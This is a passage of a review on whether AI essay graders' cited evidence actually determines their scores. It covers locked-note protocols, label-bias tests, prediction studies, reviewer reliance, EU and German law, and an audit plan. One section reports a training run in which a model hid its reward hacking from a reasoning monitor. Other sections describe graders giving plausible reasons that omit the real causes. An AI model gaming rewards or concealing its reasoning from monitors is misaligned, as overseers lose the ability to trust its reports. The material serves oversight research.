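Suppose the original essay gets 4.0 and the altered one 3.2. If copying the list's activations from the original run into the altered one raises the score to 3.8, the recovery is (3.8 − 3.2) ÷ (4.0 − 3.2) = 0.75, so most of the sentence's effect passes through the list. Editing the list's text can't show this, because the activations at the list's positions depend on the essay as well as on the list's words.

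If the score hardly changes in step 2, the cited sentence had little direct effect, though the old list may have kept the score up. Rerunning the grader with a new list would test this possibility. If cited sentences affect the score no more than uncited ones do, the grader is not citing the passages that mattered most. If step 6 changes the quotation but not the score, the grader probably chooses its quotations separately from its scores.

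Copying activations would come closer to the third level than steering does, because the grader itself produced the copied activations for the essay. The main complication is that the altered essay no longer contains the sentence quoted in the list, and a grader might lower its score because of the mismatch. The experimenter could repeat the test with a list that says only "offers specific evidence" and see whether the results hold.

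## Grading methods that make the score depend on the citations

Several groups have tried to build graders whose scores must depend on the evidence they cite. The simplest designs only have the grader give its evidence before the score. Stricter ones control what the grader can read when it scores, or calculate the score with a formula. These designs guarantee more about how the score depends on the grader's notes, but every gap in the notes also affects the score.

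### Asking for the evidence first

The weakest method is to instruct the model to base its score on the evidence it cites. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives an example for essay scoring, a prompt with instructions to identify the evidence in the essay, match it to a score point in the rubric, and then explain the link. The model should use only features that the rubric names, and should score a longer essay higher only if the extra text adds evidence.

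This advice is sensible, but nothing enforces it, because the model still has the whole essay in its input when it picks the score. The graders that Terentowicz and colleagues tested also listed errors before scoring, but their scores often stayed the same when the list changed.

### Passing the evidence to a second step

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) splits grading between two calls to a language model. The first call reads a student's answer and fills in a form based on the rubric. For example, one science rubric gives 3 points for a valid conclusion plus two ways to improve the experiment, 2 points for two of these three elements, and 1 point for one. The form records whether the answer has a valid conclusion and which improvements the student suggested. The second call then assigns the score.

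The second call also receives the student's original answer, so that it can correct mistakes in the form. It could therefore ignore the form and score the answer directly. The researchers didn't test for this by altering forms, though this rubric would make the test easy. If the score depends on the form, changing "valid conclusion" from true to false should lower it by exactly one point.

They compared the method with a single call that scored the answer directly. The table gives agreement with human scores as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. QWK penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

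| Task | GPT-4o, one call | GPT-4o, AutoSCORE | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, AutoSCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Biology answers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| English answers | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Essays | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The method improved agreement for both models on English answers and essays, where the rubrics have the most components. This doesn't show that the scores came from the forms, since a second pass over the answer might improve agreement by itself.

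The forms also contained errors. When two trained annotators checked 258 science answers, the form was right about the valid conclusion in 90% of cases but had the exact number of design improvements in only 72%. Letting the second call see the original answer is a reasonable precaution against such errors, but it removes any guarantee that the score depends on the form.

### Locked notes and irrelevant labels

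Tapwal and colleagues tested whether irrelevant labels influence a judge less if it writes evidence notes before deciding. Their judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr. Each judge compared 1,000 pairs of summaries and could pick either summary or call a tie. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality.

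The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to an LLM and summary 2 to a traditional summarization program, although the second label was false for these pairs. The flipped labels swapped the two, and the placebo labels looked credible but gave no information. In a fourth condition, the judge gave a verdict with flipped labels, then saw the "true" ones and could revise it.

The researchers compared three protocols:

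- In the direct protocol, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- In the criteria protocol, the judge has to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- In the locked protocol, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion with quoted passages and no verdict. It then gives each summary 0 to 5 points per criterion, using only those notes, and the totals decide the ranking.

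The table shows the lowest and highest percentages among the five judges.

| | Direct | Criteria | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, no labels | 0 | 71–84 | 82–94 |
| Picked summary 1, no labels | 46–55 | 10–21 | 3–9 |
| Picked summary 1, true labels | 75–100 | 66–92 | 4–9 |
| Picked summary 1, flipped labels | 75–100 | 65–90 | 4–9 |
| Picked summary 1, placebo labels | 23–100 | 13–88 | 4–10 |
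| Revised the verdict after seeing the true labels | 76–85 | 76–82 | 5–22 |

With locked notes, no kind of label changed a judge's rate of picking summary 1 by more than one percentage point. With direct verdicts, the true labels raised it by 29 to 49 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but sampling error can't explain a difference that large on 1,000 pairs.

The effect of the locked notes is less clear. Most of the verdicts were ties, and a judge that always called a tie would pass all of these label tests. Ties were usually the right answer, since of two people who compared 100 of the pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. But the experiment needed a second set of pairs in which one summary was clearly better, to check that the protocol could still find it. The researchers did compare LLM summaries with those of traditional programs, and the judges picked the LLM's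 at least 97% of the time, but the researchers don't say which protocol the judges used.

In their direct verdicts, the judges picked summary 1 more often with both the true and the flipped labels. If they had simply followed the labels, flipping them should have reversed this preference. Mistral and Zephyr picked summary 1 for all 1,000 pairs under both sets, yet they revised 76% and 82% of their verdicts when the true labels replaced the flipped ones. Perhaps asking again was enough to change the verdicts. Repeating the question with the same labels would have tested this.

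One of the paper's main measures can also mislead. Its anchoring ratio divides the movement towards the verdict that a label favours by all the movement that the label causes:

anchoring ratio = movement towards the favoured verdict ÷ (movement towards the favoured verdict + movement towards the opposite verdict + movement into ties)

If a label changed one verdict in 1,000, and that verdict moved in the favoured direction, the ratio would be about 1.00. With locked notes, Qwen's ratio was 0.77, although only about 1% of its verdicts had moved towards the label. The raw percentages in the table are therefore safer to compare than the ratios.

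The notes weren't really locked, either, because the printed prompt includes the document, both summaries and their labels alongside the instruction to score from the notes. A judge could still read everything while scoring, so the protocol is a firmer way of asking for evidence before the score.

### A real lock

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, enforced the restriction with two calls. The first wrote the evidence, and the second received only that saved evidence and chose the better answer. Singh compared this setup with a single call that both collected evidence and gave a verdict. The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, made 24,000 judgments in all on three datasets of human preferences.

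The lock reduced the judges' agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points and made their verdicts change with the order of the answers 8 to 10 points more often. A three-call version that gathered evidence on each answer separately also did worse. The single call with evidence performed about as well as ordinary judging.

In the locked design, the second call reads only the written evidence, so the verdict depends entirely on it. The order of the answers mattered more in this design, which suggests that the evidence often left too little to decide on. Some of the lost agreement might reflect qualities that people reward but a judge doesn't write down, such as tone, but that wouldn't explain the larger effect of order.

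Singh recommends keeping the evidence as a record for auditors but letting the judge read the original answers when it decides. That preserves accuracy, but an auditor again can't tell whether the recorded evidence influenced the verdict.

### A fixed checklist and verified quotations

Another approach is to break the score into small decisions and check each quotation automatically. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, call their version RULERS. It has three stages:

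1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, usually of 20 items. A program then locks the checklist, so that every text in the task faces the same one.
2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the sentence it is supposed to come from.
3. A formula adds up the items for each trait, such as organization. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, then converts the trait scores into a final score.

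In one example, a student argues for joining the "Seagoing Cowboys", who carried aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge marked the essay's position as clearly present and quoted its opening sentence, including the misspelling "defineatly". The trait scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the final score was 4, which matched the human score.

On argumentative essays, RULERS with GPT-4o-mini reached a QWK of 0.71, compared with 0.46 when the same model scored the essays directly. Calibrating the direct scores on the 200 human-scored essays that RULERS used raised their QWK to 0.54, so calibration explains part of the gain. Hong and colleagues also ran AutoSCORE on these essays, without calibration. It did about as well as direct scoring with GPT-4o-mini (0.47 against 0.46) and slightly worse with GPT-4o (0.39 against 0.44), so its earlier gains may not carry over to other essays.

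The quotation check guarantees that the quoted words exist, but not that they support or influenced the judge's decision. In the printed output, each item's mark comes before its quotation, and these models have no hidden reasoning, so the quotation cannot affect the mark.

The quotations don't enter the final calculation either. In the worked example, the statistical model receives eight numbers: four trait scores, the essay's length, the judge's confidence and uncertainty, and an indicator for ties. An essay's length can therefore affect its score directly without appearing in any rationale.

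When the researchers removed the quotations and the quotation check, agreement on the essays fell from 0.71 to 0.68. The standard error of the 0.68 was 0.04, so the drop could be noise. Similar drops on the other three datasets make it more likely that citing evidence helps a little, but most of the agreement evidently didn't depend on it.

### Computing the score by a rule

A score is tied most strongly to its evidence when a fixed formula computes the score from that evidence. TIGERScore, a 2023 method for grading generated text, works this way. According to Terentowicz and colleagues, the model lists errors with a penalty for each, and the score is the sum of the penalties. If the penalties are −4 and −1, the score is −5, and deleting the second error changes it to −4.

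Someone who edits a penalty therefore knows exactly how the score will change. Terentowicz and colleagues call the method fully faithful with respect to the final score, but say that it agrees less well with human judgments than methods in which a model predicts the score. They don't say how much less. A sum of penalties can't account for a merit that outweighs an error, or for two errors that are really the same one.

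The formula also doesn't control how the model sets the penalties. A model that initially judges a text to be poor could list more errors or set higher penalties until the total matches that judgment.

A simple check can catch some penalties that have no basis in the text. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that summarize clinical evidence, computes its scores from a weighted checklist. Before using the checklists, its developers sent the judge every criterion with an empty answer, which should meet none of them. On 14 of 30 items, the judge applied the penalty for refusing to answer because it treated the empty answer as a refusal. After the developers reworded that criterion, the judge passed the check on all 745 active criteria of 65 items. This is a deletion test that removes the whole text, so it can show that the judge marks a criterion as met without any evidence,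 but not which passage it uses when there is text.

A rule can also limit a judge's influence without replacing its score. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) sorts candidate answers into tiers by how well evidence supports them. The judge's scores rank answers within a tier but can't move an answer to a higher one. A fluent but unsupported answer therefore can't beat a supported one because of the judge's score alone, though the judge's bias can still affect the order within a tier.

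### Training a grader to follow the mark scheme

Developers can also train the grader itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, trained Qwen3-8B to mark school exam answers. They first looked for the steps where its reasoning went wrong. After each step k, they had the model state a mark immediately and recorded the probability of each possible mark m. This gives an expected mark and its distance from the examiner's mark m*:

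expected mark(k) = sum over m of m × p(m after step k)

error(k) = |expected mark(k) − m*|

A step that sharply increases the error is a likely mistake. In one four-mark question, the model correctly credited two points, then rejected two correct phrases because their wording differed from the mark scheme. The researchers gave the model the examiner's mark and a completed checklist and had it rewrite only that step. They kept rewrites that led to the right mark and trained the model on them, along with reasoning that had been correct from the start.

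A second phase used reinforcement learning to reward marks close to the examiner's and penalize reasoning during which the expected mark moved too far from the examiner's mark.

The training improved accuracy. On a Chinese short-answer benchmark, average QWK across three subjects rose from 0.73 to 0.79. On biology questions from English school exams that the model hadn't seen in training, QWK rose from 0.52 to 0.58.

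Wu and colleagues then edited the mark scheme instead of the student's answer or the grader's notes. If every correct point becomes worth twice as much, the marks should double. The table shows how far the model's marks moved, divided by how far they should have moved. A value of 1 means the model followed the change exactly. The figures exclude answers that the model gave zero under the edited scheme.

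| Change to the mark scheme | Before training | After the first phase | After both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more marks for every quality level | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Double the marks for every quality level | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Half the marks for every point | 1.47 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 times the marks for every point | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Double the marks for every point | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

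The models followed changes to quality levels fairly well, with or without training. When points became worth more, even the trained models' scores moved less than 40% of the way to what the new values required. The models seem to keep applying their own standard for what an answer deserves, even when the mark scheme in the prompt sets a different one.

This test concerns the rubric, not the citations. A grader could pass it by forming an overall impression and converting that to whatever scale the mark scheme uses.

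The training might even encourage a grader to decide early. A grader whose expected mark is right from the first step and never moves gets no penalty in the second phase, even if it hasn't yet considered any evidence. The rewritten steps in the first phase also come from a model that already knew the mark. The trained grader doesn't know the mark when it starts, so it can't directly copy reasoning from a known mark. Still, the study doesn't test whether training makes the grader's marks depend more on the passages it cites.

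### Removing what the explanation leaves out

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that removes whatever the grader doesn't cite, instead of making the grader use the evidence it does cite. The method targets incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, rather than unsound ones, which credit something that didn't.

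One question asks which of two people is better qualified to be a nurse. GPT-3.5 usually picked the woman, and still did after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations never gave gender as a reason. In such a case, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second model lists the concepts in the question, such as gender, age and skills, and finds the ones that the explanation doesn't credit.
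3. The second model removes those concepts from the question.
4. The first model answers the shortened question in a new session, and the user sees only this answer and its explanation.

Gender can't directly influence the second answer because it is no longer in the question. So the method changes the answer to fit the explanation. The guarantee holds only if the second model identifies and removes the right concepts and the first model attributes its answer to the same concepts both times.

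Luo and colleagues measured faithfulness with the same kind of correlation between influence and mentions that Matton and colleagues used. On questions with a planted hint, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. On questions designed to bring out social bias, it rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B (0.78 to 0.79), and the uncertainty ranges overlapped for all the models. Qwen3.5-9B often credited different concepts when asked the same question again, so the concepts removed varied from run to run.

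The study didn't test graders. The method looks well suited to removing cues such as "written by a teacher", which graders rarely report using. It would work badly on the text of an essay. If a grader cites one sentence of the bicycle-lane essay and the method deletes the other 23, the grader has to score a single sentence.

The method also doesn't help with unsound explanations. If a grader cites the sentence about Mill Street but bases its score on some other feature, the method leaves that sentence in place and the citation is still false.

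### Bias in choosing the evidence

Even when the notes fully determine the score, they don't show how the grader selected what to put in them. In the strictest design described here, one call lists evidence from the bicycle-lane essay, and a program checks that every quotation is exact. A formula then gives a 4 if the list contains specific evidence and a 3 if it doesn't.

Without a label, the first call quotes the Mill Street sentence in 20 of 50 runs. In the other 30, it quotes only general remarks, such as "Bicycle lanes make a town nicer for everyone." The average score is 3.4. With the label "written by a teacher", it searches more thoroughly for strengths and quotes the Mill Street sentence in 40 of 50 runs, so the average rises to 3.8. Every quotation is accurate and every score follows from its list, but a reader of any one list can't see that the label raised the average.

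The removal method has the same weakness. The label may influence which concepts the first explanation credits, and only those remain for the second answer.

Suppose a model, rather than a formula, scores the notes. An experimenter can separate bias in the notes from bias in the scoring by saving the notes from runs with and without the label and having the model score each set both with and without it.

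| | Scoring step sees no label | Scoring step sees the label |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written without the label | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Notes written with the label | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The label adds 0.2 points through the scoring step and 0.4 through the choice of evidence. Hiding the label from the scoring step removes only the 0.2. Hiding it from both steps removes all 0.6, and this is easy to do when the cue is a separate label.

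Another method keeps the verdict out of the first step. *EVIDENT* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that operate software through its on-screen interface, has its judge start by listing what is visible in the screenshots, such as prices, dates and selected filters. The judge must not yet decide whether the agent succeeded or compare the screenshots with the agent's final answer. This gives it less reason to pick evidence that suits a verdict. But this is again only an instruction, and a model may still form a view of whether the agent succeeded while it reads the screenshots.

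Developers can't hide cues that are part of the text, such as poor spelling or a plain style. To test for their influence, an experimenter could add spelling mistakes to the rest of the bicycle-lane essay, leave the Mill Street sentence untouched, and count how often the grader still quotes it. If the grader quotes it less often, the mistakes are affecting its choice of specific evidence, which they shouldn't.

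People would first have to mark all the relevant evidence in real answers. Annotators did this for 258 science answers and 370 biology answers when they checked AutoSCORE's forms, but the paper reports only overall error rates. Splitting the errors by answer length or spelling would show whether the first step overlooks good evidence more often when a student writes badly.

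## What human oversight can rest on a grader's reasons

How faithful a grader's reasons need to be depends on what people use them for. A teacher may want to check that one score is defensible, and a student may want to contest it. A developer may want to know what a grader rewards before training another model on its scores. An exam board may want to predict how the grader will mark essays it hasn't seen yet.

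### What each use needs from a rationale

A teacher who checks a single score often doesn't need the grader's reasons to be faithful. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade law exams, separates three questions about a quotation: whether the passage exists, whether it means in context what the grader takes it to mean, and whether it justifies the points. A candidate may state a rule only to reject it, so a person has to read the passage in context. If all three answers are yes, that part of the score is well justified, even if the grader arrived at it by counting words. The teacher still has to look for evidence against the score that the grader may have left out.

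A student can rely on a grader's stated reason to contest a score only if it is the real reason. Suppose the grader gives the bicycle-lane essay a 3, saying it has no specific evidence, and the student points to the sentence about Mill Street. Correcting the mistake should raise the score if the supposed lack of evidence was the real reason. But if the real reason was the spelling, a second run may produce another 3 with a new explanation. Having a person mark the essay afresh protects the student better, because the grader's real reason then no longer matters.

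Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments* that test takers, test developers and the people who rely on test scores all need faithful explanations, and that a prompted language model can't reliably provide them. Their conclusion seems too strict for checking one score but about right for the other uses. In their system, AnalyticScore, a language model marks which statements from a fixed list appear in a short answer, and a formula adds up their weights. Anyone who finds a wrong mark can correct it and recalculate the score, which is what a student with a complaint needs. On ten questions, AnalyticScore's agreement with human scores was on average within 0.06 QWK of the best opaque method's.

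A developer who plans to train on a grader's scores needs reasons that are both faithful and fairly complete. The trained model will learn whatever raises the score, including features that no rationale mentions. If a grader credits specific evidence but also adds half a point for length without saying so, the trained model will learn to pad its answers, even if every rationale is true.

An incomplete rationale can still help predict scores if the causes it names also apply to other essays. Researchers can test this by comparing the predictions that people or models make with and without the rationale.

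### Predicting answers from explanations

The best case for rationales comes from such prediction tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covered 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might read a patient's description, judge whether the patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The study measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

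gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, so the explanations contained usable information about how the models decided.

Most of the gain, however, seems to come from reading any sensible reason for the answer, rather than the model's own explanation in particular. When the researchers swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only about 2 to 4 points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, for example).

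Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The gain was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and largest on diabetes cases, at 43%. Essay marking also calls for value judgments, so the gain from a grader's explanations may be closer to the low end, but the study didn't include grading.

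People gained much less in an experiment from January 2026. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it and an altered version of the question. One kind of alteration replaced a word, such as changing "car" to "sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

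| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions by people | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Each phase had 700 predictions, so the improvement was 14 more correct predictions. Confidence rose far more than accuracy, although a second phase might raise confidence by itself. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, but did harm when they supplied a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one volunteer read that mail carriers have less dangerous work than some other people, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

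The same study also used language models as predictors, and explanations seemed to raise their accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the models, unlike people, could reply that they were unable to guess, which counted as wrong. In one typical condition, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 48% to 81%, mainly because it guessed more often. Among the questions on which it did guess, accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.

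Explanations that GPT-4 and the other models wrote after their answers helped these predictors as much as reasoning written before the answer. So an explanation can help with prediction even when it can't have caused the answer.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that looks for the causes of a model's behaviour by experiment. It has the model answer a prompt 30 times, picks out an unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation costs about $1–2. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses.

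The researchers also used the results of these experiments to train models to explain their own behaviour. On new cases, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific edits that often didn't have the predicted effect. In a separate test, a model trained to predict the effects of edits on itself did no better than a different model trained on the same data, whereas the earlier study found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, and the same is true for a grader.

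### Do reasons help reviewers catch wrong scores?

Organisations that have people review AI scores usually hope the AI's reasons will help reviewers spot mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that LLM judges' output often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong. The controlled studies of how people use such explanations involve other tasks, and their results conflict.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that an explanation made people more likely to accept a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The explanation also made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, explanations helped people working on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, both when the AI's answer was right and when it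 was wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people who read its explanations did better than the AI alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. *LLM4Trust* (2026), a smaller study with 20 volunteers, found that explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25% on questions about evaluating trust. These average gains could still include cases where a wrong explanation made someone surer of a wrong answer.

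One possible reason for the disagreement is that an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to find the flaw in a bad argument. If so, essay grading falls somewhere in between. A reviewer can check a quotation against the essay, but can't check as easily whether the essay deserves a 4.

Nagl lists as an open question whether examiners would correct a confident but wrong proposal from an AI grader. They may not, because human second markers tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. Nagl therefore recommends that examiners form their own view before they look at the AI's score. This takes longer, but a reviewer who skips it may check only whether the quoted passage exists.

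### Can a second model check the reasoning?

Human review is slow, so a developer might have another language model check the grader's reasons. Mittal and Arike (March 2026) tested three models on this kind of work in *C2-Faith*. They took 450 maths solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible one that didn't follow. A checking model either judged that step given the previous steps or searched the whole solution for a flaw. The table shows how often each model reported a flaw.

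| Checking model | Flawed step | Sound step | Flawed solution | Sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% |

The models were fairly good at judging single steps. On whole solutions, they raised false alarms in 40–55% of cases, so their high detection rates are much less impressive. They named the exact flawed step in only 56–68% of the altered solutions.

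The models were worse at noticing missing reasoning. When the researchers deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of a solution, the models still rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4. Some deleted steps may have been routine, but the ratings only weakly followed those from a reference run in which GPT-4.1 could see what was missing. This result is more worrying for a grader's rationale, because a checker would need to notice when the rationale omits a cause of the score.

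Newer models would no doubt do better on the maths. The harder problem is that the study uses "causality" to mean that a step follows logically from earlier steps, which can also be true of the steps in an argument constructed afterwards to justify a conclusion.

A plausible explanation can also mislead a model that checks another grader's reasons. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the answers to questions about images fixed and varied only the explanations beside them. The explanations could change the judges' verdicts, but the size of the effect depended on the judge and the dataset. A second model is still useful for checking thousands of quotations, but it should mark the essay before it reads the first grader's reasons.

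### When training rewards or penalises the reasons

A developer who finds a bad reason in a rationale, such as praise for length alone, may want to train the grader not to write it, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. That model was doing tasks, not grading, but a grader would have a similar incentive.

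Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The figures concern reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.

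Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop.

A grader penalised for praising length could keep favouring length but write about clarity instead. Rewarding reasons that resemble human ones carries the same risk. It is safer to leave the reasons out of the reward and use them to find problems. A developer who rewards them anyway should test the grader by editing the texts it grades, and keep those edits out of training.

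### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that evaluate learning outcomes count as high-risk. According to Nagl, who covers the law as of October 2026, a university that uses one must keep its logs, tell candidates about it and appoint competent people to oversee it. A candidate may demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The duties of providers and users start on 2 December 2027.

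The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a score can be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The person scored may then ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

German examination law is Nagl's main example of national rules. Examiners must give candidates the essential reasons for a grade, but not a reason for every point. They must read and evaluate every script themselves, and reconsider the grade if a candidate raises substantiated objections. Courts can check, among other things, whether the examiner applied the same standards to everyone and avoided improper considerations.

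Whether a plausible but unfaithful reason satisfies these rules depends on how far a human examiner was involved in the grading. If an examiner evaluates the script independently and adopts the AI's wording because it fits, the reasons describe the examiner's own judgment, and it matters little how the AI reached its score. If the examiner merely signs off the AI's grade, the personal evaluation is missing, however good the reasons look. For a fully automated grade, an unfaithful reason seems to fall short, because it names principles that the grader did not apply. It could also hide an improper consideration, such as the candidate's name. Courts may not share this interpretation, and Nagl notes that even the meaning of "substantive review" by a person is unsettled.

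A rationale also does not show what role the system played in the decision. To establish that, a university needs a record of the model version, the prompt, the proposed grade and any change the examiner made.

### An audit an organisation could run

Suppose an exam board wants to know how far it can rely on the reasons an AI essay grader gives for its scores. The board keeps the model version, prompt and rubric fixed and picks 100 essays from across the score range. It writes down which results it would accept, then runs these tests.

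| Test | Control | Result that supports relying on the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each essay ten times unchanged | None (this measures the noise) | Scores and cited evidence stay similar |
| Check that quotations exist and support the remarks | Empty, off-topic and copied-question essays | Few errors, and minimum scores for the controls |
| Replace the cited passages, along with any others that could earn the same credit | Replace uncited passages of the same length | Cited passages move the score more, and in the right direction |
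| Alter the grader's evidence list and leave the essay alone | Rescore with the original list | The score follows the altered list |
| Add a label such as "written by a teacher" | A label of similar length with no information | The score stays the same, or the rationale mentions the label when the score changes |
| Have people predict the scores of edited essays with the rationale | No rationale, or another model's rationale for the same score | The grader's own rationale gives the best predictions |
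| Give reviewers some deliberately wrong scores with rationales | The same scores without rationales, mixed with correct ones | Reviewers catch more wrong scores and don't reject more correct ones |

The repeated runs come first because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress, both a model's answers and its explanations vary between identical runs. The uninformative label is modeled on the placebo labels that Tapwal and colleagues used. For the altered lists, the board should, where possible, use lists that the grader wrote in other runs, since the grader may give little weight to text it did not write.

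For the passage test, the board should calculate how much more each essay's score changes when cited passages are replaced than when uncited ones are. It should estimate the uncertainty from the spread of these differences across the 100 essays, because ten runs on one essay are not ten independent pieces of evidence. CHIVE counts an edit as effective if it changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, counts it as ineffective if the change is at most 15, and excludes edits that fall in between. The board could set similar thresholds in score points.

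People who judge the results shouldn't know what the board hopes to find. In the data for *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for example, one language model described each edit to a prompt without knowing its effect, and the same yes-or-no question was used to judge whether each response showed the behaviour. Likewise, whoever checks the essay rationales for mentions of a label shouldn't know whether the score changed.

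With ten runs each, the unchanged essays and the tests of passages, lists and labels require about 7,000 gradings, which a program can run unattended. People need to do the edits, the quotation checks and the tests with reviewers.

The checks an organisation needs depend on how it uses the scores. A school whose teachers mark every essay themselves and use the AI as a second opinion needs only the repeated runs, the quotation checks and the test with reviewers. A developer who will train on the scores most needs the passage and label tests, plus a search for causes nobody has thought of. CHIVE's approach would suit that search. The developer would pick essays with surprising scores, have a model propose edits that might reveal the causes, and grade the edited essays again.

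The board has to repeat the audit when the provider changes the model. Nagl cites a study in which updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and an update could also change which passages affect the score.
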